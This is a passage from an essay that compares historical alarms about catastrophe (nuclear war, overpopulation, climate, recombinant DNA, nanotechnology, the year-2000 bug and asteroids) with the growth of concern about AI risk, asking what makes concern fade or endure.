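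| 1984 | 3 minutes | Superpower relations at a low point |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Arms race, climate change, biological threats and AI |

Experts and the public often worried at different times. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved the hands of its Doomsday Clock away from midnight in 1960, when the campaign against nuclear testing was near its height, and towards midnight in 1968, when hardly anyone was protesting about nuclear weapons. In 1963 the experts shared the public's relief. Eugene Rabinowitch, the *Bulletin*'s editor, moved the hands back five minutes that autumn, and a few months later complained that Americans' acute concern had not lasted.

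But the Clock is a poor measure of risk. Its minutes do not correspond to probabilities, so nobody can say how much more dangerous two minutes is than three. The hands stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis, probably the most dangerous two weeks of the Cold War, because the crisis ended before the *Bulletin* could react. The board that sets the Clock now also considers climate change, biotechnology and AI, so the 2026 setting does not mean that nuclear war is more likely than it was in 1953. And the *Bulletin* created the Clock to rouse the public, which gives the board a reason to avoid reassuring settings.

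Experts can also miss dangers that governments keep secret. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine commander wanted to use a nuclear weapon because he thought he was under attack, but another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, overruled him. The incident remained largely unknown until 2002.

### Did the danger fall with the attention?

Boyer points out that nuclear fear depends on both the size of the arsenals and the chance that someone will use them. Between 1963 and the late 1970s the arsenals became more destructive, but the chance of war probably fell after the missile crisis. We can't tell which change mattered more, but the weapons that had terrified people in 1962 still existed in 1969, when hardly anyone named them as a leading problem. Concern fell much further than the danger plausibly could have, so a loss of interest in AI risk would not show that the concern had been mistaken.

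The absence of a nuclear war is only weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 study that put the chance of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 at 61%, or about 1.4% a year if the risk was constant. At that rate, the chance of getting through the 17 years from 1963 to 1980 without one was 79%. If the risk was only 0.1% a year, the chance was 98%. Avoiding war was likely at either rate, so those 17 years do little to show which is right. Beard and Bronson think it is too early to say what the odds were.

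Similarly, the movement's remaining campaigners can't prove that they prevented a war, because a long peace would look much the same if they had achieved nothing.

### Where the comparison fails

The first wave of fear about nuclear war was a response to harm that had already happened. Nuclear weapons had killed well over 100,000 people in two cities before anyone formed a national organisation against them, and in the 1950s fallout could be measured in milk. Nobody has seen AI cause a catastrophe of that kind, so the first AI-risk organisations were founded on an argument about future harm. The claims about extinction are more alike, since nuclear winter is also a prediction from models that nobody can test in full.

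Governments owned nuclear weapons, and two of them held most of the world's stockpile, so an agreement between Washington and Moscow could change a great deal at once. The most advanced AI systems are built by private companies, which compete with each other and with companies abroad. The nuclear movement also didn't depend on fortunes made from weapons, whereas much of the money now on its way to AI safety comes from shares in AI companies. A fall in the value of those shares could badly hurt the donors. FAS didn't face that risk, although it had to worry about congressional investigators and unpaid bills.

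The 1963 test ban made nuclear weapons easier to forget by moving the explosions underground. Ordinary people had no use for the bomb and rarely saw any sign of it after that. AI is unlikely to disappear from view in this way, because hundreds of millions of people use it every day. Familiarity could still make AI seem harmless, as nuclear power made atomic technology seem harmless. But new models and new failures keep appearing in public, and a single treaty could not hide them as the test ban hid nuclear explosions.

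## Historical comparison: population, resource limits and climate

Paul Ehrlich, who later wrote a book on nuclear winter with Carl Sagan, became famous for warning in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve because the world was overpopulated. Scientists were already measuring the rise of carbon dioxide in the air by then, and climate change became an international political issue twenty years later. Public concern about overpopulation has since mostly faded, while concern about the climate has lasted through several drops in attention.

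### The population bomb

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) based its warning on compound growth. A population that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, because the people it adds have children of their own. Kenya's was on course to double in 23 years, so by then the country would need twice as much food and power and twice as many doctors just to maintain its living standards. Ehrlich thought food production in poor countries was already falling behind population growth. He forecast that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s.

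Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would outgrow the food supply. In a Down To Earth obituary, *Paul Ehrlich, often called alarmist for dire warnings about human harms*, a scholar connects Ehrlich to Malthus through two bestsellers of 1948, one by William Vogt and the other by Fairfield Osborn. Beard and Torres describe both books as full of racial prejudice and concerned with the survival of "The West".

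Rich donors had also taken an interest in population growth long before the public did. John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in 1952, and the Ford Foundation soon began to pay for research on birth control. Resource mobilisation theory would predict this order of events. David Brower of the Sierra Club, the conservation group that helped to publish Ehrlich's book, wrote in its foreword that audiences had at first complained when he mentioned population, but within a few years complained more loudly if he forgot to mention it.

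Readers ignored the book at first, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but by 1971 it had sold more than two million copies. The Conversation's *A long fuse* reports that Ehrlich appeared more than 20 times on *The Tonight Show* and became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a new campaign group in Washington. He had a vasectomy to set an example. Governments acted too, and the United Nations started a population fund in 1969.

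### The famines that did not come

Ehrlich's population forecast was fairly good. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968, and a doubling time of 35 years implied 7 billion by 2003. The population reached 7 billion in 2011. His food forecast was badly wrong. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new high-yielding wheat when The Population Bomb came out, and India's wheat harvest grew by more than half between 1965 and 1970. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations, which also paid for population control, had funded much of the plant breeding.

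At ten million deaths a year, 100 million people would have died in the 1970s. Even in the 1960s, which included part of China's worst famine, major famines killed 29.7 million people, according to Our World in Data figures quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026). In the 2010s, they killed 1.1 million. The article emphasises the 99% fall in the death rate between those two decades, but the 1960s were exceptionally bad, and the Chinese government's policies caused much of the starvation in that decade.

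Ehrlich's defenders can reach larger death tolls by counting children who died of diseases that hunger had made worse, but his other prediction, that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, was still wrong. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, reports that the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and that undernourishment in developing countries fell from 37% around 1970 to 8.2% in 2024. The 8.2% appears to be the United Nations' estimate for the whole world, so the fall in developing countries was probably somewhat smaller, though still very large.

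Campaigners against nuclear weapons can at least argue that their warnings helped prevent the disaster. Ehrlich had ruled out that argument for his own warning by writing that people would starve "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". The first edition of *The Population Bomb* put the famines in the 1970s, and the revised edition of 1971 put them in "the 1970s and 1980s". The revised edition also states that the next nine years "will probably tell the story", but the famines he predicted did not happen in those years.

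### The limits to growth

The Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and the Scottish scientist Alexander King founded the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders, in 1968. The club asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the world's long-term prospects, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the study. The team's book, *The Limits to Growth*, came out in 1972.

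The researchers built a computer model, World3, that linked population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources. In the "standard run", which continued existing trends, industry grows until the best mines and wells are exhausted. It then has to spend more and more of its capital on extracting what is left, so it can't replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output falls, which causes farming and health care to decline, and the population collapses during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the supply of resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Other runs, with early limits on births and industrial growth, produced a stable and fairly prosperous world.

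*The Limits to Growth* said that growth would reach its limits within the next hundred years if trends did not change, according to the passage Beard and Torres quote. Reason describes the book as projecting "imminent economic collapse", but its claim was conditional and had a deadline of 2072, so defenders are right that the prosperity of the 1980s did not refute it. Some of the confusion came from a table showing how soon known reserves of various minerals would run out if consumption kept growing. Critics treated those dates as forecasts, although the authors knew that people would find more reserves.

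The model has matched later data better than its reputation suggests. In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared it with thirty years of data and found that the world had followed the standard run quite closely. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 with four scenarios. The best matches were the one with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with very rapid technological progress, which ends in a much milder decline.

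But most of the scenarios stay close together until about 2020. A good fit up to then shows that the team projected growth well, which any competent forecaster might have done by extending the trends of 1972. It is weak evidence for the collapse that people worry about, and it is too early to know whether the model is right about that.

### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought that people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies, using less or inventing substitutes. He was much less famous than Ehrlich, and the historian Paul Sabin told the public radio station WUTC (2014) that this seems to be why Simon proposed a bet to Ehrlich.

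In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten for their bet with Simon, and worked out how much of each they could buy for $200. Simon would pay the difference if the $1,000 basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay if it cost less. All five metals became cheaper and the basket lost 58% of its real value, so in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

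The article *Better lucky than good* compares Simon's side of the bet to a short sale, in which an investor profits when a price falls. Ehrlich could lose at most $1,000, since prices can't go below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. Simon accepted the worse terms, which suggests that he really believed prices would fall.

Simon was also lucky. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%, and the 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich. But an earlier study they cite found that Simon would have won a bet over the whole twentieth century.

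These results are compatible because a price that doubles in one decade and halves in the next ends where it began, but its average gain per decade is 25%. The 98 periods also overlap so much that they contain only about ten separate decades, and the data end during a commodity boom. Metal prices evidently swing too widely for one bet to settle anything about long-run scarcity, and this would have been true even if Ehrlich had won.

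Ehrlich was not persuaded by losing his bet with Simon. Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, quotes him comparing Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says things are going well as he passes the tenth floor. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* objects that a loser can't reject a measure he accepted in advance, which seems fair.

Simon offered to bet again, for up to $20,000 and on any resources Ehrlich chose. Ehrlich wanted to bet that global temperatures would rise. They never agreed on terms, though temperatures did rise. Ehrlich's choice of measure shows that the argument had by then moved from running out of materials to damaging the systems people depend on.

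### What the alarm helped to justify

Ehrlich wrote that the United States must have population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". For India, he favoured sterilising fathers of three or more children, with the United States providing helicopters and surgical instruments. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complains that a tribute in a leading scientific journal called him a visionary and left this out. Ehrlich also supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries judged beyond saving, and he counted India among them. If the American government had followed that advice, it might have caused the famine he was predicting.

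India's government suspended civil liberties in June 1975 and pushed sterilisation hard over the next two years. Officials had quotas to fill, and some withheld wages, licences or housing from men who refused. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in the peak year, and many patients died from careless operations. Anger at the campaign helped defeat Prime Minister Indira Gandhi in the election of March 1977.

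China restricted most couples to one child from 1980. Song Jian, a missile scientist and one of the policy's main designers, had learned about Club of Rome-style population modelling on a visit to Europe. Chinese women were already having fewer than three children each on average, down from nearly six in 1970, so much of the fall in births came before the policy. The government kept the policy until 2015. China's population is now shrinking, and Reason reports that on current trends it will fall by more than half by 2100.

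Ehrlich was only one cause of these policies. India had run a family-planning programme since 1952, and both governments had their own reasons for wanting fewer births. But officials could also cite foreign experts and donors who said disaster was near and certain. If hundreds of millions of people are about to die, almost any compulsion can look merciful. Anyone who is sure extinction is close could justify compulsion in the same way.

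The Chinese case is also a reason not to treat institutionalisation as a sign that a concern was sound. Once the policy had its own officials, fines and targets, it continued for decades after the reason for it had gone.

### How concern about the climate survived

Charles Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 420. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has scientists review the research and report every few years. In 1990 Congress passed a law that required a research programme and a regular national assessment. Governments agreed a United Nations climate treaty in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015.

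Public concern was much less steady. Gallup has asked Americans for decades how much they worry about global warming. The share who worried "a great deal" was 40% in 2000, 26% in 2004, 41% in 2007, 25% in 2011 and 45% in 2017. In 2010, 48% thought the news exaggerated the problem.

The last of these slumps began before November 2009, when hackers published emails they had stolen from British climate researchers, although many people blamed the emails for it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who saw solid evidence of warming fell from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. The recession better explains the timing, since unemployment had reached 10% by then. Republican politicians were also turning against a bill to limit emissions, which failed in the Senate in 2010.

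In January 2010, the IPCC admitted that its latest report was wrong to say that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. Like Ehrlich, it had given a date for disaster that was much too early. But the mistake was one paragraph in a report of thousands of pages, and after other scientists caught it, the IPCC withdrew the claim and then accepted an outside review of its procedures.

Work on climate change continued through the slump. Britain had passed a law in 2008 with binding emissions targets, the IPCC had already begun its next assessment, and researchers kept their grants. When American concern recovered after 2015, people could draw on several more years of data and a new treaty. Downs would have expected the agencies to survive. His model explains the recovery less well, because by 2017 concern was higher than at its previous peak.

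Institutions did not guarantee lasting concern about climate change everywhere. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and began to leave again in 2025. Global emissions are also far higher than when the IPCC started work, so people can worry about a problem for decades without solving it.

### Why the two fared differently

State funding does not distinguish the cases well. Governments funded large population programmes, and the United Nations Population Fund still exists, but its purpose has changed. At a conference in Cairo in 1994, governments largely replaced population targets with goals for women's health, education and choice. Peters and Hogwood would count this as succession, but hardly anyone at the fund now works to prevent the catastrophe Ehrlich described.

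Organised opposition also doesn't explain why concern about climate outlasted concern about population. The Catholic Church, feminists and many economists opposed population control for different reasons. Climate policy had richer opponents, including oil, coal and car companies that formed a lobby in 1989. They delayed laws and probably deepened the slumps in concern about climate, but the concern survived.

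Scientists agreed more about climate than about population, though the difference is easy to overstate. In 1993, 58 of the world's scientific academies signed a statement calling for population growth to end within the next generation's lifetime. They agreed that growth was a serious problem, which is much less specific than agreeing that mass famine was coming. Climate scientists, by contrast, agree on a measured trend and its main cause.

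Concerns about population and climate differed most in how accurate their predictions were. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched what happened, and the number rose to 14 after they corrected for wrong guesses about future emissions. The physics was mostly right even when the modellers misjudged what people would do. Ehrlich's forecast depended on what farmers and parents would do, and both changed their behaviour. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, just as he was writing, and is now below 1%.

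These two cases support the evidence explanation of how concern grows and fades. Worry about population shrank as forecasts failed and births fell, and worry about the climate recovered as temperatures kept rising. But with only two cases and at least four differences between them, we can't measure how much each difference mattered. The cases do show that distinguished scientists and generous donors can be badly wrong about an approaching catastrophe, and that a collapse in public interest doesn't always mean a concern is over.

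AI safety has features in common with both the population debate and climate science. Its researchers can measure what AI systems do and keep collecting results, much as climate scientists did at Mauna Loa. But there is no agreed method for turning those results into a probability of extinction. That step depends partly on what companies, governments and future machines will do, and Ehrlich went wrong on a similar step. Anyone who predicts near-certain disaster by 2030 is also taking the risk Ehrlich took when he set a deadline.

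## Historical comparison: recombinant DNA, nanotechnology, the year-2000 bug and asteroids

Four smaller alarms resemble AI safety in ways that nuclear war, population and climate do not. In the 1970s biologists paused their own recombinant DNA experiments, which had not hurt anyone. In the 1980s an engineer warned about nanoscale machines that did not exist and founded an institute to prepare for them. Programmers spent the late 1990s fixing the year-2000 bug, which might have crippled the world's computers, and astronomers still search for asteroids that could end civilisation.

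### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and Robert Pollack, a scientist there, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation "a pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg dropped the experiment in early 1972.

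Many of the researchers entering the field were biochemists who had never learned to handle dangerous microbes. Two public bodies, the National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, paid for a first meeting about the hazards, which drew about 100 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California in January 1973 (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

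Later that year new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone two types of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria resistance genes they lack, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have complied. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

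About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. They disagreed until the last hour. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how a laboratory could be liable for an accident and predicted that the government would insist on a say, which made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next day, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement, over the protest of a participant who had not seen its wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had signed the moratorium letter.

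The statement let research resume under precautions that depended on the estimated risk. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted it as interim rules the following day. The full guidelines of 1976 set four levels of physical containment, the strictest of which required airlocks and showers. Some experiments also called for bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

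Public alarm peaked after the scientists had settled their differences. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about a total ban on the research, which would have stopped work at Harvard and MIT. Congress debated several bills but passed none.

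At a meeting in 1977, specialists concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it infected mice far less easily than the virus itself did. NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 little oversight remained. Some of Asilomar's organisers proposed making the remaining rules voluntary and abolishing the committee they had asked for. LeRoy Walters, a former committee member, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution delayed research by two or three years at most.

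Evidence may not have been the only reason for the change. A new biotechnology industry wanted looser rules, governments worried about foreign competition, and much scientific uncertainty remained when the controls were lifted. But the people who had raised the alarm were among those who withdrew it, as we would expect if evidence had changed their minds.

Grace (2015) concludes in *The Asilomar Conference* that the feared dangers were "close to non-existent". She adds that the scientists may still have been right to worry. Biologists disagree about whether those scientists should have known better.

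The alarm produced very few new organisations. NIH funded most of the research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding grants, and one committee with a small staff did most of the work. The committee later began reviewing gene therapy. It survived an NIH director's attempt to abolish it in 1996, and in 2019 NIH renamed it and widened its remit to other emerging biotechnologies (NIH 2019). The guidelines also lasted, and NIH (2025) credits them with setting the safety framework for much of today's research. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy on biohazards to replace them (NIH, *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*). So the institutions created in response to a largely mistaken fear have lasted half a century, partly because they were useful for other things.

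Grace found two main differences between the effort on recombinant DNA and AI safety in 2015. Eminent molecular biologists led the effort on recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led the effort on AI risk. The biologists were also dealing with experiments they could already do, while AI safety researchers were preparing for dangers at least 15 years away. Both differences have since shrunk, but a third has not. Biologists could test their main fear on mice in a sealed room, while no one has a comparably safe way to test whether people could control a superintelligent machine.

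The organisers also limited the meeting to questions its participants could answer. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, points out that they left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda, and that only one participant was a bioethicist. The discovery that accidents were unlikely therefore did not settle whether someone might misuse the technology on purpose.

### Nanotechnology

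In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He expected them to cure diseases and create great wealth, but he also warned that they could multiply out of control. If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. If they could feed on plants and animals, they might consume the biosphere, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

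Drexler, Christine Peterson and James Bennett founded the Foresight Institute in the same year to help society prepare for the technology. Many early members came from the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies. The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor later funded two offshoots. Foresight's founders, like those of the Singularity Institute, wanted the technology they warned about to be developed.

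The wider public heard the warning in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might be able to make them. He wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous research. In the same year the American government set up the National Nanotechnology Initiative to greatly increase funding for nanotechnology research.

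The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that assemblers could not work. Their "fingers" would be made of atoms, he said, so they would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place and too sticky to release the atoms they were moving. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules without them. Smalley ended their 2003 exchange of letters by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

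Neither man proved his case, but federal grants followed Smalley's view of the field and went largely to new materials and tiny electronic devices. The scientists who received them had good reason to distance themselves from grey goo. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering advised regulators to worry about whether loose nanoparticles were toxic. The same year Drexler co-wrote a paper arguing that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming replicators, so the kind of accident he had described was unlikely, though someone could still build such replicators deliberately.

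Scientists' tests allayed the fear of recombinant DNA, but fear of assemblers faded largely because nobody built one. Specialists in existential risk worried about nanotechnology for longer than the public did. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom ranked its deliberate misuse first among the sudden disasters that might cause extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute informally surveyed participants at its 2008 conference, and their median estimate of the chance that nanotechnology weapons would cause human extinction by 2100 was 5%, the same as for superintelligent AI.

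Nanotechnology is a useful comparison for the growth of AI safety because in 2008 the two dangers had much the same supporters, the same philosophical argument and the same estimated probability. Over the next decade AI improved rapidly while molecular assemblers remained hypothetical, and donors and researchers concentrated on AI. This supports the view that evidence drove the growth of AI safety, since an argument and a network of believers were evidently not enough to produce similar growth for nanotechnology. The comparison is imperfect because AI safety also persuaded respected specialists such as Stuart Russell, while the best-known chemist in the nanotechnology debate disputed the danger.

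The Foresight Institute survived by broadening its interests. It now supports work on AI safety, biotechnology, neurotechnology and space as well as molecular machines. Drexler later wrote about AI at the Future of Humanity Institute. A count of surviving organisations would include Foresight as a success, although the danger it was founded to address attracts little attention today.

### The year-2000 bug

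Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. A program that read "00" as 1900 might reject a valid credit card, calculate a century of interest or stop. A few programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but most managers assumed that someone would replace the old software before 2000. Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought the problem to a wider audience in 1993 with an article in *Computerworld* called "Doomsday 2000".

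Governments and companies then spent heavily. The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. President Clinton appointed a council to coordinate the work, and the World Bank helped pay for an international centre that shared information between countries. Consultants profited from the alarm, but the companies that hired them were paying to fix their own systems and did not want to overspend.

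In the US, alarm about the year-2000 bug peaked well before the deadline. Some families stored food and a few moved to the countryside, but Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting major problems fell during 1999 as banks and utilities reported that they were ready.

Some systems did fail. Thousands of British shops had trouble with card payments in the last days of December because their machines were already processing dates in January. The Pentagon could not use some spy-satellite data for several hours, and radiation monitors at a Japanese nuclear plant stopped reporting. The worst documented harm was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, where a date error led to incorrect estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But planes kept flying, and almost everyone still had electricity.

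The temporary bodies closed within months, as their founders had intended. Little remained except newer software, better lists of the systems companies depended on, and a popular belief that the experts had raised a false alarm.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The year-2000 bug is the standard example of the prevention paradox, in which a danger that people avert looks afterwards like a false alarm. (Epidemiologists also use the term when a measure that greatly benefits a population may do little for each person in it.) A simple calculation shows how little a quiet New Year's Day alone can tell us about whether the danger was real.

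Suppose that in 1998 an observer saw an even chance that the bug would cause a disaster if nobody fixed it, and a 90% chance that repairs would prevent one. The probability that the danger was real and the day passed quietly was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The probability that there was no danger and the day passed quietly was 0.5. After a quiet day, the chance that the danger had been real is therefore

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5) ≈ 47%.

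The observer should barely change her mind. To learn more, she has to look at places that made few repairs. The economist John Quiggin did, and concluded that much of the money was wasted, because countries and small businesses that had made few repairs had few serious problems.

Suppose that, if the danger was real, each group of unprepared places had an 80% chance of visible trouble. If one such group had no trouble, the 0.45 would fall to 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, and the chance that the danger had been real would fall to 0.09/0.59, or about 15%.

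Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared places were not comparable. Countries such as Italy and Russia depended less on old mainframe computers, and many businesses received corrected software from their suppliers without doing any work. If those places had only a 30% chance of trouble, the figure is 0.315/0.815, or about 39%. The dispute over the bug is therefore mostly about whether the unprepared places were a fair test.

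Both sides are probably right, but about different systems. Engineers testing banks' software found real date faults, some of which would have corrupted accounts. They also checked vast numbers of lifts, valves and other devices whose chips turned out not to depend on the year.

If a decade passed without disaster after strict rules on AI took effect, the same problem would arise. Critics would call the rules unnecessary, and supporters would say they had worked. Researchers could narrow the dispute by comparing companies with weak safeguards to those with strong ones, or by testing systems with the safeguards removed. But these comparisons would work best for ordinary failures, because researchers can't observe whether humanity would have gone extinct without the safeguards.

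### Asteroids

People imagined defending the Earth against objects from space long before they could do it. Beard and Torres report that Lord Byron wondered whether people might one day use steam to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. Scientists took little interest in the danger until 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists published a study of a thin layer of clay from the time when the dinosaurs died out. To explain why the clay contained so much iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, they proposed that an asteroid about ten kilometres wide had hit the Earth. In 1991 geologists identified a crater of about the right age and size in Mexico.

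Astronomers had already begun small searches for nearby asteroids, and they now had a better argument for funding. In 1992 a NASA team proposed a survey to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. Two years later astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. NASA adopted the 90% target in 1998, with a ten-year deadline, and announced in 2011 that it had reached the target.

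Public interest probably peaked in 1998, when two Hollywood films showed attempts to save the world from an impact, but the work continued. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, a much harder task. NASA had found fewer than half of them by then, but its annual budget for the work rose from about $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. In 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

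Private donors were less reliable. The B612 Foundation, a charity co-founded by former astronauts, wanted to build its own space telescope for about $450 million. It raised only a small part of the money and eventually gave up the plan.

The surveys reduce uncertainty about an impact even if no asteroid is deflected. Ord puts the average risk of a strike by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide at about 1 in 6,000 per century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the chance of a strike in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000.

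Concern about asteroids has lasted for several reasons. Each asteroid that astronomers track is one fewer to worry about, so politicians can see what the funding has achieved. The programme is cheap and threatens no industry. More observations also settle most scares quickly. In early 2025 the estimated chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, then fell almost to zero within days as astronomers refined its orbit.

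AI safety has no such list of hazards to work through, and its advocates' proposed remedies would cost powerful companies a great deal. The asteroid case therefore shows what institutionalisation looks like, but it is a less useful guide to how AI safety might achieve it.

### The cycle of technology panics

Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, gives a general reason to distrust fears of new technology. In "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics" (2020), she compares the worry about teenagers and social media to earlier worries about radio, comics and television. In 1941 a paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio or at the cinema, but hardly anyone now thinks of radio as addictive.

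Orben describes four stages:

1. A new technology changes how people behave, especially the young, and parents and journalists become worried.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start again from the beginning, with little use of what others learned from the previous technology.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy, and by the time they have an answer, a newer technology has replaced the old one as the main worry.

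The name refers to Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill for ever. She complains mainly about slow, repetitive research and does not conclude that every worry is baseless.

The cycle may not apply to fears of catastrophe. Orben's examples concern effects on the average user. Researchers can measure these in the millions of people who already have the technology, and can correct mistakes later. A catastrophe could happen even while the average user was content, and might leave no time for correction. Who raises the alarm also differs. Parents and politicians worried more about radio than broadcasters did, while molecular biologists were the first to worry about recombinant DNA.

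The third and fourth stages may carry over better, given how quickly AI systems change and the complaints that safety researchers reinvent existing methods.

### The four cases side by side

| | Recombinant DNA | Nanotechnology | Year-2000 bug | Asteroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A plan in 1971 to put tumour-virus genes into gut bacteria | Drexler's book of 1986 | Two-digit dates and a fixed deadline | Evidence in 1980 that an impact killed the dinosaurs |
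| Who raised the alarm | Leading molecular biologists | An engineer, then a computer scientist | Programmers and consultants | Physicists, geologists and astronomers |
| Organisations and money | One NIH committee, backed by control of grants | The Foresight Institute, with private money | Temporary task forces, and $300–600 billion for repairs | NASA surveys with a public budget |
| Peak of alarm | 1976–77 | 2000–03 | 1998–99 | 1990s |
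| Outcome | Tests and experience were reassuring | Nobody has built an assembler | Few serious failures, for disputed reasons | Astronomers have found most of the large ones, and none is on course to hit |
| What remained | Safety rules and a committee with a new remit | An institute that works on other subjects too | Better software and some cynicism | A permanent programme |

### What historical cases can't show

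This table could support almost any estimate of how often alarms about catastrophe are justified. The fear of recombinant DNA was mostly wrong, and the danger from asteroids is real but small. Whether the alarms about the year-2000 bug and nanotechnology were justified depends on what would have happened if programmers had not repaired their software, or if chemists had tried to build assemblers. Adding nuclear war, population and climate gives seven cases, which is still far too few to calculate a useful percentage.

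The people who choose historical cases for comparison usually have an interest in the result. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the institute commissioned Grace's study because people sometimes cited Asilomar as a success for scientists who had spotted a danger early. Grace chose which features to compare after talking to Alexander Berger, then at GiveWell, about why AI safety efforts seemed unpromising to him. She reported that the danger had hardly existed, which was somewhat inconvenient for MIRI, but an organisation worried about AI had still chosen the case. Critics of AI safety usually cite the famines Ehrlich predicted and the year-2000 bug.

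Searching for similar cases can introduce its own bias. AI Impacts has collected past efforts that resemble work on AI risk, such as the physicist Leo Szilard's attempt in the 1930s to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI, including Asilomar. Because both lists include only occasions when somebody acted, they can show what helped those people but not how often others in the same position did nothing.

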